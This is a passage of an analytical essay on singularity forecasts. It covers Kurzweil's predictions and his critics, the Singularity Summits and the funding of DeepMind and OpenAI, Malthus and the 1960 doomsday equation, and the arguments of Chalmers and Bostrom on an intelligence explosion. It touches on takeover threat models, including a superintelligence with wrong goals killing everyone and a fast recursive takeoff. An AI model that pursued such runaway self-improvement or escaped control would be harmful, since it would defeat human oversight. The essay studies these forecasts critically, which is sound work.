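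Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), writing that Kurzweil's timetable would require a massive acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Brain science advances irregularly, through discoveries nobody can schedule. It is also slowed by what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating a brain from scans would still require knowing how its parts behave. Building from scratch would be slowed by the same complexity,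 and AI research in 2011 was not improving exponentially.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument against the complexity brake, which he had already used against Kelly, was that the human genome contains the brain's design and, without its repetitions, comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes, less than many ordinary computer programs. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a fairly short set of rules, applied over and over.

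This limits how long the design can be, but not how hard it is to work out. A short program can take years to understand, and the genome only works inside a cell and depends heavily on that cell's chemistry. The writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) gave a simpler answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that people can model systems they don't understand, so superhuman intelligence needn't wait for a theory of the mind.

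Events have supported Cannon, since developers built today's AI models without a detailed science of the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would not keep to Kurzweil's schedule. According to Becker, the best scans of living brains from outside the skull were not appreciably sharper in 2024 than in 2000. But Allen and Greaves were wrong about how much slow progress in brain science would delay AI. AI Impacts had noted that their essay offered too little evidence to show that building AI from scratch would be slow, and developers succeeded by building it that way.

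More computing doesn't bring a proportional gain in ability, however. Becker cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement in weather forecasting, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. This matches Murphy's Counterpoint, the rule Vinge suggested in 1998. Linear gains in chess rating can still take a program from beginner to world champion, so the finding doesn't rule out superintelligence. But it does contradict the assumption in Kurzweil's description of 2045 that a billion times more computing means a billion times more intelligence.

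### Kurzweil's dates in late 2026

Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper through changes in method. After single processors stalled, graphics chips that run thousands of calculations at once took over much of the work. But the doubling time, which he expected to keep shrinking, grew to two years or more. He predicted that supercomputers would match his figure for the brain by 2010, and they did in 2012. Personal computers fell further behind his predictions. In late 2022 Nvidia's best consumer graphics card cost about $1,600, which is close to $1,000 in 2001 money. It performed about 80 trillion calculations per second, or several hundred trillion of the less precise kind that AI uses. That was about 30 to 250 times too slow to meet his 2023 date. His 2005 book gives a wider range for the brain, starting at 100 trillion, and the card had just about reached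 the low end of it.

Becker's own figure for personal computers, around a trillion operations per second, is reasonable for the main processor but leaves out the graphics chip.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 has held up better than his reasoning for it. Most AI researchers thought it absurdly early when he proposed it, but serious forecasters now consider something close to it possible. Whether he is right will depend on the wording of the prediction. If AI has to do everything any person can do, it must match the best specialists in every field and also cook, nurse and repair roofs, and three years is very little time for that. Even if only intellectual work counts, Ord's forecast allows for a much later date.

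Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor sets an easier test. According to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Kapor staked $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030. Researchers in San Diego ran five-minute text conversations in 2025, and judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. The bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to fake, but Kurzweil now has a good chance of winning.

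If he wins, that will be only weak support for his law, because the recent growth in AI owes more to spending than to falling prices. The growth in AI chips has been 3.3-fold a year, whereas doubling computing speed per dollar every two years yields only a 1.4-fold gain a year. The brain-scanning route he preferred contributed almost nothing. He does deserve credit for suggesting in the 2001 essay that people might train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all of the world's literature. That is close to what happened, though he listed it as one possibility among several and expected it about ten years too early.

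Kurzweil's wider record is harder to score. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, but independent assessments have put the figure much lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* complains that many of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to disprove. His prediction that computers would disappear by 2010, for example, might just mean that they would get smaller. Others were clear and failed, such as his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40.

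### From a mailing list to the Summits

Kurzweil gave the singularity a mass audience, but a small group of technology enthusiasts, many of them in California, were already discussing it. Max More, who had argued with Vinge in 1998, started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The name was meant as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. The magazine covered AI, life extension, freezing the dead for later revival, and libertarian politics. The institute's mailing list had more influence than the magazine, and Bostrom was active on it as a graduate student. When Kurzweil's essay appeared in 2001, one member called it "a pretty good essay", and Molloy (2001) pasted the full text into a message in case it vanished from the internet.

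Another regular was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was 20, with backing from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and the institute turned to preventing that. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky relied on Good's argument and gave little weight to Kurzweil's smooth curves.

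The two camps nevertheless shared a stage at the first Singularity Summit, which the institute helped to organise at Stanford University in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the main attraction. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, supported the event and gave the institute more than a million dollars over the following years. The Summit became an annual conference, moving between the San Francisco area and New York. Kurzweil spoke regularly, and the other speakers included critics as well as believers. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) found Kurzweil's closing talk in New York largely a rehash of his book and of his talk the day before. Two years later, hundreds of people came to hear about topics including when machines might become self-aware, according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*.

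The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of people at the 2008 Summit in San Jose. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) calls himself that year's "token skeptic". Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan replied with areas where science had made little or no progress, such as cancer, schizophrenia and the question of how brains produce minds. He also told the audience about a drug trip that he had not enjoyed, in which he had become a godlike cosmic computer.

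Horgan treated the movement as a joke then, but now says it scares him, both because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the richest men in the world have adopted versions of the idea and allied themselves with President Trump. He is still not a believer, and he still thinks science has made no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness since 2008. That is too harsh on cancer research, where drugs that help the immune system attack tumours have saved many lives. Horgan's alarm is consistent with his doubts, because an idea can gain rich and powerful supporters without gaining any evidence.

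Kurzweil's standing in Silicon Valley rose quickly in these years. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University, a business that charges executives and entrepreneurs for courses on fast-changing technologies and, despite its name, does not grant degrees. Google and the software company Autodesk helped pay for it. In 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering at the personal invitation of its co-founder Larry Page.

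### DeepMind and OpenAI

The Summits' most important consequence was helping the founders of DeepMind meet Thiel, whose venture firm became one of the company's first investors. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Shane Legg, who had written his doctorate under Marcus Hutter, were starting the AI company in London in 2010. They wanted to build AGI, which few investors then took seriously. Both spoke at that August's Summit in San Francisco, partly in the hope of meeting Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of making a pitch. Thiel invited the two men back to explain their plans, and his firm later invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported price of at least $400 million.

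Thiel's investment is good evidence that the Summits influenced the history of AI. He could have made it without thinking the singularity likely, because a company with a one-in-twenty chance of success can be a good investment if the potential return is large enough. DeepMind's later achievements don't confirm Kurzweil's law, since the company's founders needed only the much weaker belief that AGI was possible and worth attempting.

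DeepMind's sale led fairly directly to OpenAI. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and was alarmed that Google would control it. In 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine more intelligent than people might be impossible to control. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build such AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several researchers announced OpenAI that December, and backers including Thiel pledged a billion dollars. According to Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets*, OpenAI's stated aim was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This displeased Yudkowsky, who by then wanted governments to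 halt such work.

The money arrived well before most specialists agreed with the idea. The year after OpenAI's launch, Markoff (2016) reported in *The New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Some later reconsidered. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had dismissed superintelligence as a minor concern, but in 2023 he began warning that it might be only a few years away.

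## Malthus, the 1960 doomsday equation and the comparison with AI

Critics of AI forecasts often compare them with old predictions about population. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus argued that population would always press against the food supply. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions. And in 1960 three researchers in Illinois calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. These predictions went wrong in different ways, so whether an AI forecast resembles them depends on which one the critic means. The 1960 calculation is closest to the singularity because the researchers assumed a feedback loop in which more people find better ways to live, which allows still more people.

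### Malthus's two ratios

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, claimed that population grows geometrically when nothing checks it, doubling at regular intervals, while food grows arithmetically, by the same amount each time. He took his doubling time of 25 years from the United States, where land was plentiful. For Britain, he supposed that every 25 years farmers could add as much food as the whole island produced in 1798, which he thought was more than anyone could reasonably hope for. By his count, Britain had about seven million people and enough food for them. After 25 years it would have 14 million people and still enough food. After 50 years it would have 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after 75 years, 56 million people and food for 28 million. Over 225 years, population would grow 512-fold and food tenfold.

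Malthus argued that people cannot outnumber their food supply for long, so he expected hunger, disease and other miseries to hold the population back before it grew 512 times larger. He was writing against William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected human life to improve almost without limit. Malthus was the sceptic in that dispute, and he accused the optimists of forgetting the limit on food.

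His deduction is valid, since a quantity that keeps doubling must eventually overtake one that grows in a straight line. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), calls the conclusion inescapable for anyone who accepts the premises and waits long enough. But the premises stopped holding. Malthus's 225 years ended in 2023, when world population had grown about eightfold, from roughly one billion to eight billion. Even the tenfold increase in food he allowed would have been enough. For much of that time, disease kept population growth well below his unchecked rate, as he would have expected. Then death rates fell, and later birth rates did too, a change known as the demographic transition. Meanwhile, farm output grew faster than population. Devereaux points out that Malthus wrote just as this transition was starting in Britain,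 when fewer people were dying but families were still large, and mistook an unusual period for the general rule.

Malthus's argument fits the centuries before him better. Before the Black Death of the 1340s, European wages tended to fall as population rose. Afterwards they often rose, because the survivors had more land each. Devereaux accepts such episodes as "Malthusian interactions" but denies that people before modern times generally lived in a Malthusian trap. World population has grown almost continuously since farming began, which would not have happened if most societies had been stuck at a ceiling. New farming methods, trade, mills and draught animals kept raising the ceiling, often before a slowly growing population could reach it. Some gains also lasted after food per person had fallen back. A Roman might eat no more than a villager in a thatched hut but still live better, with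 a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct.

Unlike Malthus, Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford, gave a date for catastrophe. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and he expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. Famines killed millions in the following decades, mostly where war or government policy kept food from people, but the deaths came nowhere near Ehrlich's forecast. In 1980 he accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon about the prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over the next ten years. As Perry (2026) explains in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?*, the two men were really betting on how many people the Earth could support. Ehrlich expected the metals to become scarcer and more expensive, but all five became cheaper after adjusting for inflation,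 and in 1990 he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was partly lucky, since metal prices swing widely and he would have lost the same bet in the 2000s. But his general view, that people find substitutes and new supplies when something runs short, has held up much better than Ehrlich's.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, rejected Malthus's fear of famine. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist who studied self-regulating systems, and all three authors worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They began with the usual equation for a population with unlimited food and no enemies:

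dN/dt = a × N

N is the number of individuals, and a is the growth rate, births minus deaths per head. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population gets more crowded, which gives an S-curve, and this works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that creatures able to communicate might do the opposite. They can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. So they made the growth rate rise with population:

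a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic.

The 1960 paper wrote mainly about cooperation, but later work has emphasised invention. *News just in*, by the mathematician Hart (2026), explains that people have an advantage over bacteria in a dish because they can think. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Yakovenko (2025), derives the same curve by tracking knowledge separately from population. In its equations, population grows faster when there is more knowledge, and knowledge grows faster when there are more people and more existing knowledge. The two eventually rise in proportion. The feedback in Kurzweil's model of computing was weaker and gave only exponential growth.

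Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The formula gives a growth rate of about 0.5 percent a year at a population of one billion, 1.1 percent at two billion and 2.1 percent at four billion. Its results differed from the 24 estimates by about seven percent on average.

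The decimal .87 corresponds to the middle of November. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke. The 1960 paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. But it also says that the evidence had to be extended only four percent beyond the last observation, which makes the forecast sound much safer than it was. The four percent is measured in years since Christ, and the equation has the population doubling infinitely many times between 1958 and doomsday.

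They also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the pattern had held for more than a thousand years, which is impressive. But run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### The forecast against the census

The table compares the formula with the actual number of people, in billions.

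| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives a population of about 8.3 billion for November 2026. The forecast was already more than three times too high in 2020, so it fails even though its margin of error runs until 2032.

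People disagree about when the formula failed. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2019 essay, dated the break to about 1960, the year the paper came out. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula remained fairly accurate until around 1993. Both dates are defensible, because the growth rate changed long before the total looked wrong. Population growth peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. By 1980 the population was growing at about 1.8 percent a year, already less than the formula required, and by 2000 at about 1.3 percent. But the formula's total had started out below the real population and didn't overtake it until the mid-1990s. Anyone checking only the total would have thought the formula was working for some twenty years after the pattern of growth had changed.

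Population could not have followed the formula indefinitely, because there is a biological limit to how fast it can grow. The formula required it to grow by half during 2024, when only about a quarter of people are women of childbearing age. But growth slowed decades before it reached that limit, because people chose to have fewer children. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for this.

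*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* did propose lowering the birth rate as a remedy, however. It called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring births into line with deaths, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to just over two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that women now have about 2.2 children on average, or fewer, as reported in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). China and India used coercion, but fertility has fallen in rich and poor countries under all kinds of government, mostly because hundreds of millions of couples chose to have fewer children.

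Von Foerster probably never believed his date. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said as much soon after the paper appeared. The complex-systems researcher Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, recalls it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). According to Rocha, von Foerster's larger point was that extending past data fails in systems that adapt and regulate themselves. The paper partly supports this reading, but it also states "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

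### Yakovenko's refit

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, increasing 2.7-fold about every 2,800 years, and then accelerated gently. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper hyperbola, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve fitted to data from 1700 to 2000 reaches infinity in 2030, three years later than in the original formula. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) similarly finds that the doomsday curve best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era, and that growth shifted to a different pattern over the last six decades.

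The refit weakens the claim that population growth throughout history pointed to a singularity in our own century. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. A hyperbola fitted in Elizabeth I's time to the population estimates he used would have been about 1,100 years out, not 110. The steep curve also covers only three or four doublings of population, which is a small sample on which to base a law of history.

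Yakovenko then replaced the infinity with a peak, using a formula that follows the hyperbola until about 2000, then levels off and falls as a mirror image of the rise. Under this formula, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's count had already reached 8.23 billion in 2025, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The fall is much harder to believe. About 60 million people die each year, so losing 2.4 billion in 32 years would take a catastrophe or an almost complete end to births. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026), and even the much lower projection by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick puts the population at nine billion in 2056.

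Yakovenko's formula fits three centuries of data very well, but fitting the rise doesn't show that it predicts the fall correctly. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a term to the 1960 equation that slows growth to zero as population approaches a maximum. This removes the infinity, but several different settings of the corrected equation fit the data. Yakovenko's date for when population would have become infinite also depends on his choice of formula. He reports that two other physicists, using data up to 2000, got reasonable fits with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050.

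### Alexander's explanation, and how AI could restart the loop

Alexander connected the break in population growth to the singularity. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different times in history. The doubling times were on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped shrinking around 1960. His explanation, which he credits largely to conversations with Paul Christiano, is that population growth had been driving the acceleration. More people made more discoveries, the discoveries produced more food, and the food supported more people. Once richer families began to have fewer children, extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Industry replaced some of the missing workers with machines, but the machines couldn't make discoveries.

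AI might repair the broken link between wealth and the number of researchers, if a company can spend its profits on more AIs that do research and their discoveries bring in more profits. Alexander thought this could restore hyperbolic growth even if the AIs were not much smarter than people, as long as the amount of research kept rising with the money. He added that some other bottleneck would eventually stop the growth, but that things could get very strange first.

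His chart is weak evidence for the straight line he saw. He measured time in years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out recent decades and makes any change in them look dramatic. If the years are counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, the last points move much closer to the line. Kurzweil's chart of milestones has the same fault. But the slowdown doesn't depend on the chart. The world economy grew by about five percent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about three percent in recent years, so its doubling time has become longer.

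Population cannot be the whole explanation either. Most inventions come from a small number of rich countries, and those countries kept adding researchers after 1960 by sending more people to university. Research effort rose quickly, but growth did not speed up. The likely reason, as Alexander acknowledges, is that the easy discoveries come first. Artificial researchers would face the same diminishing returns.

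AI would remove one delay, though. It takes at least twenty-five years to raise and educate a human researcher, while a company can copy a trained model in minutes if it has the chips to run the copy.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) works out what a loop of this kind requires for humanlike robots. It distinguishes growth in which outsiders make each new unit, as factories do with cars, from growth in which existing units help make more. Nearly all robots today are made the first way. For robots to sustain their own growth, each one must help produce more than one new robot, on average, before it wears out. A robot that contributes half a new robot over a ten-year life only slows the decline of the stock. In the paper's model, productivity per robot can also rise as the stock grows, so a population that starts below the threshold could cross it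 later if factories run by people kept adding robots. The number of robots reaches the number of people by 2050 only in a deliberately extreme test.

The same test applies to Alexander's loop, with money in place of robots. An AI researcher must earn enough over its working life to pay for more than one successor of equal value. Otherwise investors are funding the growth, and it ends when they stop.

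### Is AI doom another failed prophecy?

The bluntest comparison is Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), which matches quotations from Ehrlich with similar ones from Eliezer Yudkowsky and concludes that Yudkowsky's warnings of human extinction will prove just as wrong. The essay makes two good points. First, a false alarm can do great harm, as fears of overpopulation did when they led to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Second, people who predict catastrophe should say what would change their minds. Otherwise they can keep moving the date and never be proved wrong. Ehrlich, for example, maintained for decades that he had got only the dates wrong.

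The quotations prove little, since a true warning of extinction would sound alarming too. The comparison also concerns predictions of doom, not predictions that AI will rapidly improve itself, and either could come true without the other.

Past failures still affect how much credence a new prophecy deserves before anyone examines its details. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, starting in the first century. None came true, but nobody would be alive to compile the list if one had. The record is informative for predictions of events that people would survive, and it is mostly poor. The credence a forecast deserves also depends on what it is compared with. Superintelligence looks absurd beside religious prophecies, but less so beside technologies that some scientists thought possible and others ridiculed. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called talk of power from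 atoms "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States exploded an atomic bomb.

Suppose someone concludes from the record that a rapid takeoff has one chance in a hundred. If they then find evidence that is twenty times more likely if a takeoff is coming than if it isn't, they should raise the chance to about one in six. A bad record lowers the starting figure, but it can't show that such evidence doesn't exist or that the mechanism won't work.

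Pessimists Archive makes one substantial objection to the mechanism, which is that Yudkowsky assumes no diminishing returns to intelligence. A reader replied beneath the essay that returns must diminish somewhere, but the question is whether that happens before or after AI becomes dangerous. The human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so there is no obvious reason for the limit to lie just above the cleverest person. The reply is fair, but it shows only that AI may be able to surpass human intelligence, and gives no reason to think it would do so quickly.

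Malthus is a poor precedent for people who doubt the singularity. He expected a limit to hold, but innovation moved it. Believers in the singularity expect innovation to keep moving the limits, which puts them closer to Condorcet or Simon. Critics who say that AI progress must soon level off because chips, energy or data are finite are making Malthus's argument, and this time it may be correct. But as Devereaux says of the original argument, a limit hardly matters if it takes long enough to reach.

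The 1960 equation is the fair comparison for AI. Like many forecasts of rapid takeoff, it combined a sensible feedback loop with a curve that fitted the past. The paper assumed that no limit would slow population growth before doomsday. It was right that food wouldn't, but it missed the fall in births because it assumed that prosperity would always lead to more children. Anyone who extends a graph of AI progress by assuming that investment, chip supply and the difficulty of research will stay on their old paths risks the same mistake. Valid mathematics doesn't reduce that risk, as Solomonoff's four-year countdown to infinite computing speed shows.

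Rocha's point about self-regulation applies less neatly to AI. Couples had their own reasons to want fewer children and didn't need anyone else's agreement, while AI companies face the competitive pressure that Vinge described. But a few dozen companies depend on a small number of chip factories, which governments could restrict far more easily than births. So people might slow AI down, but it would probably take a deliberate decision.

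The failure of the 1960 equation doesn't show that AI's feedback loop will break too. Population growth did accelerate roughly as the equation required for three centuries, which is some evidence that a loop running through human minds can outpace diminishing returns for a long time, though fossil fuels may explain much of that growth. But there were already signs in 1960 that the loop might break. Birth rates had been falling in France for well over a century and were far below their old levels across western Europe, even though people there were richer and better fed than ever. Those birth rates were a better guide to 2026 than the fitted curve. For AI, the corresponding evidence is whether extra spending still produces useful research, and whether that research makes the next system a better researcher.

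## The philosophical argument of David Chalmers and David Thorstad's reply

At first, Vinge, Kurzweil and their critics argued about the singularity mostly on mailing lists, at enthusiasts' conferences and in popular books. In 2008, academic computer scientists, economists and philosophers began to examine the self-improvement loop behind the forecast. Much of their dispute was about the assumption that a more intelligent designer will build a proportionately more intelligent successor.

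### The AAAI panel and the 2008 debate

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel on AI's long-term effects. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, many of them leading researchers. The panel met in California in February 2009. Its interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and the group suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. But the report gave no argument for this judgement, and some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly.

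About five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion*, the panel's co-chair, Bart Selman, told an audience that a good fraction of AI researchers now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. He added that nobody had predicted this advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks, the method behind it. The panel's expertise was therefore a poor guide to when advances would come, but better machine vision isn't evidence that AI can improve itself.

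While the panel was at work, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same subject on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The main question in their collected posts was whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which Yudkowsky called going "foom". He thought a single project might pass a critical point and get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. One of his reasons was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet. An AI that could redesign itself would also be improving its ability to make further improvements.

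Hanson expected many inventors to share the work. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate at the time, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention helped people elsewhere make the next. On this view, no single project could outpace everyone else, because useful ideas spread and each project gets most of what it needs from outside. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

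They disagreed as much about how concentrated the growth would be as about how fast it would be. Hanson had noted that the world economy once doubled every 250,000 years, then every 900 years after the invention of farming, and every 15 years after industrialization. According to Hutter, Hanson thought machine intelligence could bring another such jump, with the economy doubling every month or even every week. That would be a rapid takeoff by most standards, but it would happen across a whole economy rather than in one laboratory.

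Hanson also asked why earlier tools that helped to build better tools had not led to runaway improvement. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped that computers would help people build better tools in a rapid loop. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, suggests an answer. Suppose Google's staff spend about 0.5 percent of working hours searching the web. If they make searching 10 percent faster, they save 0.05 percent of their time, so the next improvement comes only slightly sooner. Feedback stays weak until the tool does a large share of the work of improving itself.

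### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and then wrote up the argument for academic readers in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

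1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

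Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone could accept his whole argument and still reject a takeoff lasting months or a few years. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't make the children more intelligent by getting better at reproduction. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers called such methods extendible.

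The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which he used to support the third premise. The thesis assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can build is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best its designer could build. Repeating this step 49 times gives more than a hundredfold gain. If the gains shrink instead, each machine may still build a better one, as Good claimed, but their intelligence can level off far short of superintelligence.

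The thesis only has to hold for some type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But it doesn't determine how long a generation takes, so to get "soon after", Chalmers added the assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Chalmers also showed that the argument needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it, rather than a single thing called intelligence. An explosion in programming would matter much less if scientific judgement or political skill did not follow, a kind of failure Chalmers called a correlation obstacle. He called diminishing returns a structural obstacle, perhaps the most serious of that kind, but thought an intelligence explosion was most likely to be prevented by people or machines choosing not to build the next generation.

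The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries. In his reply, also titled *The Singularity* (2012), Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. He called it a "mild disappointment" that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument's success might depend on it.

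The best test of the thesis came from a discussion at Berkeley, where a teacher in the audience said that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. Chalmers then rewrote Good's argument with a "superteacher" in place of the machine. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. The wording is almost the same as Good's, but few people would believe the conclusion. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. AI is different because its designers can change the machine's "brain" as well as its education, but someone has to establish this separately, since Good's reasoning alone doesn't show it.

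### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. Suppose an AI scores 100 on some scale and does all the work of improving itself, supplying 100 units of effort a month. If each extra point takes 20 units, it gains five points in the first month. By the time its score reaches 200, it supplies 200 units a month, and how many points it then gains each month depends on how recalcitrance has changed.

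| Effort needed per point at a score of 200 | Gain per month | Growth per month | Shape if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (four times as much) | 2.5 points | 1.25% | slowing |
| 40 (twice as much) | 5 points | 2.5% | linear |
| 20 (unchanged) | 10 points | 5% | exponential |
| 10 (half as much) | 20 points | 10% | hyperbolic |

The formula is true by definition, so its predictions depend on the values put into it. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise sharply. People would invest more as AI neared the human level, and the system would then reach a point he called the crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. He also expected recalcitrance to stay low or fall. He concluded that the move from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take minutes to days (a "fast takeoff") or months to years (a "moderate" one).

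Some of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance were one-time gains. A human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet, or its owners might buy it far more hardware. A good reply in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion was that developers would probably have used any easy source of improvement on the way to human-level AI, so little of it would be left. This is largely what happened. Companies trained their models on much of the public internet, using enormous numbers of chips, while the models were still far less capable than people at most work.

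### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

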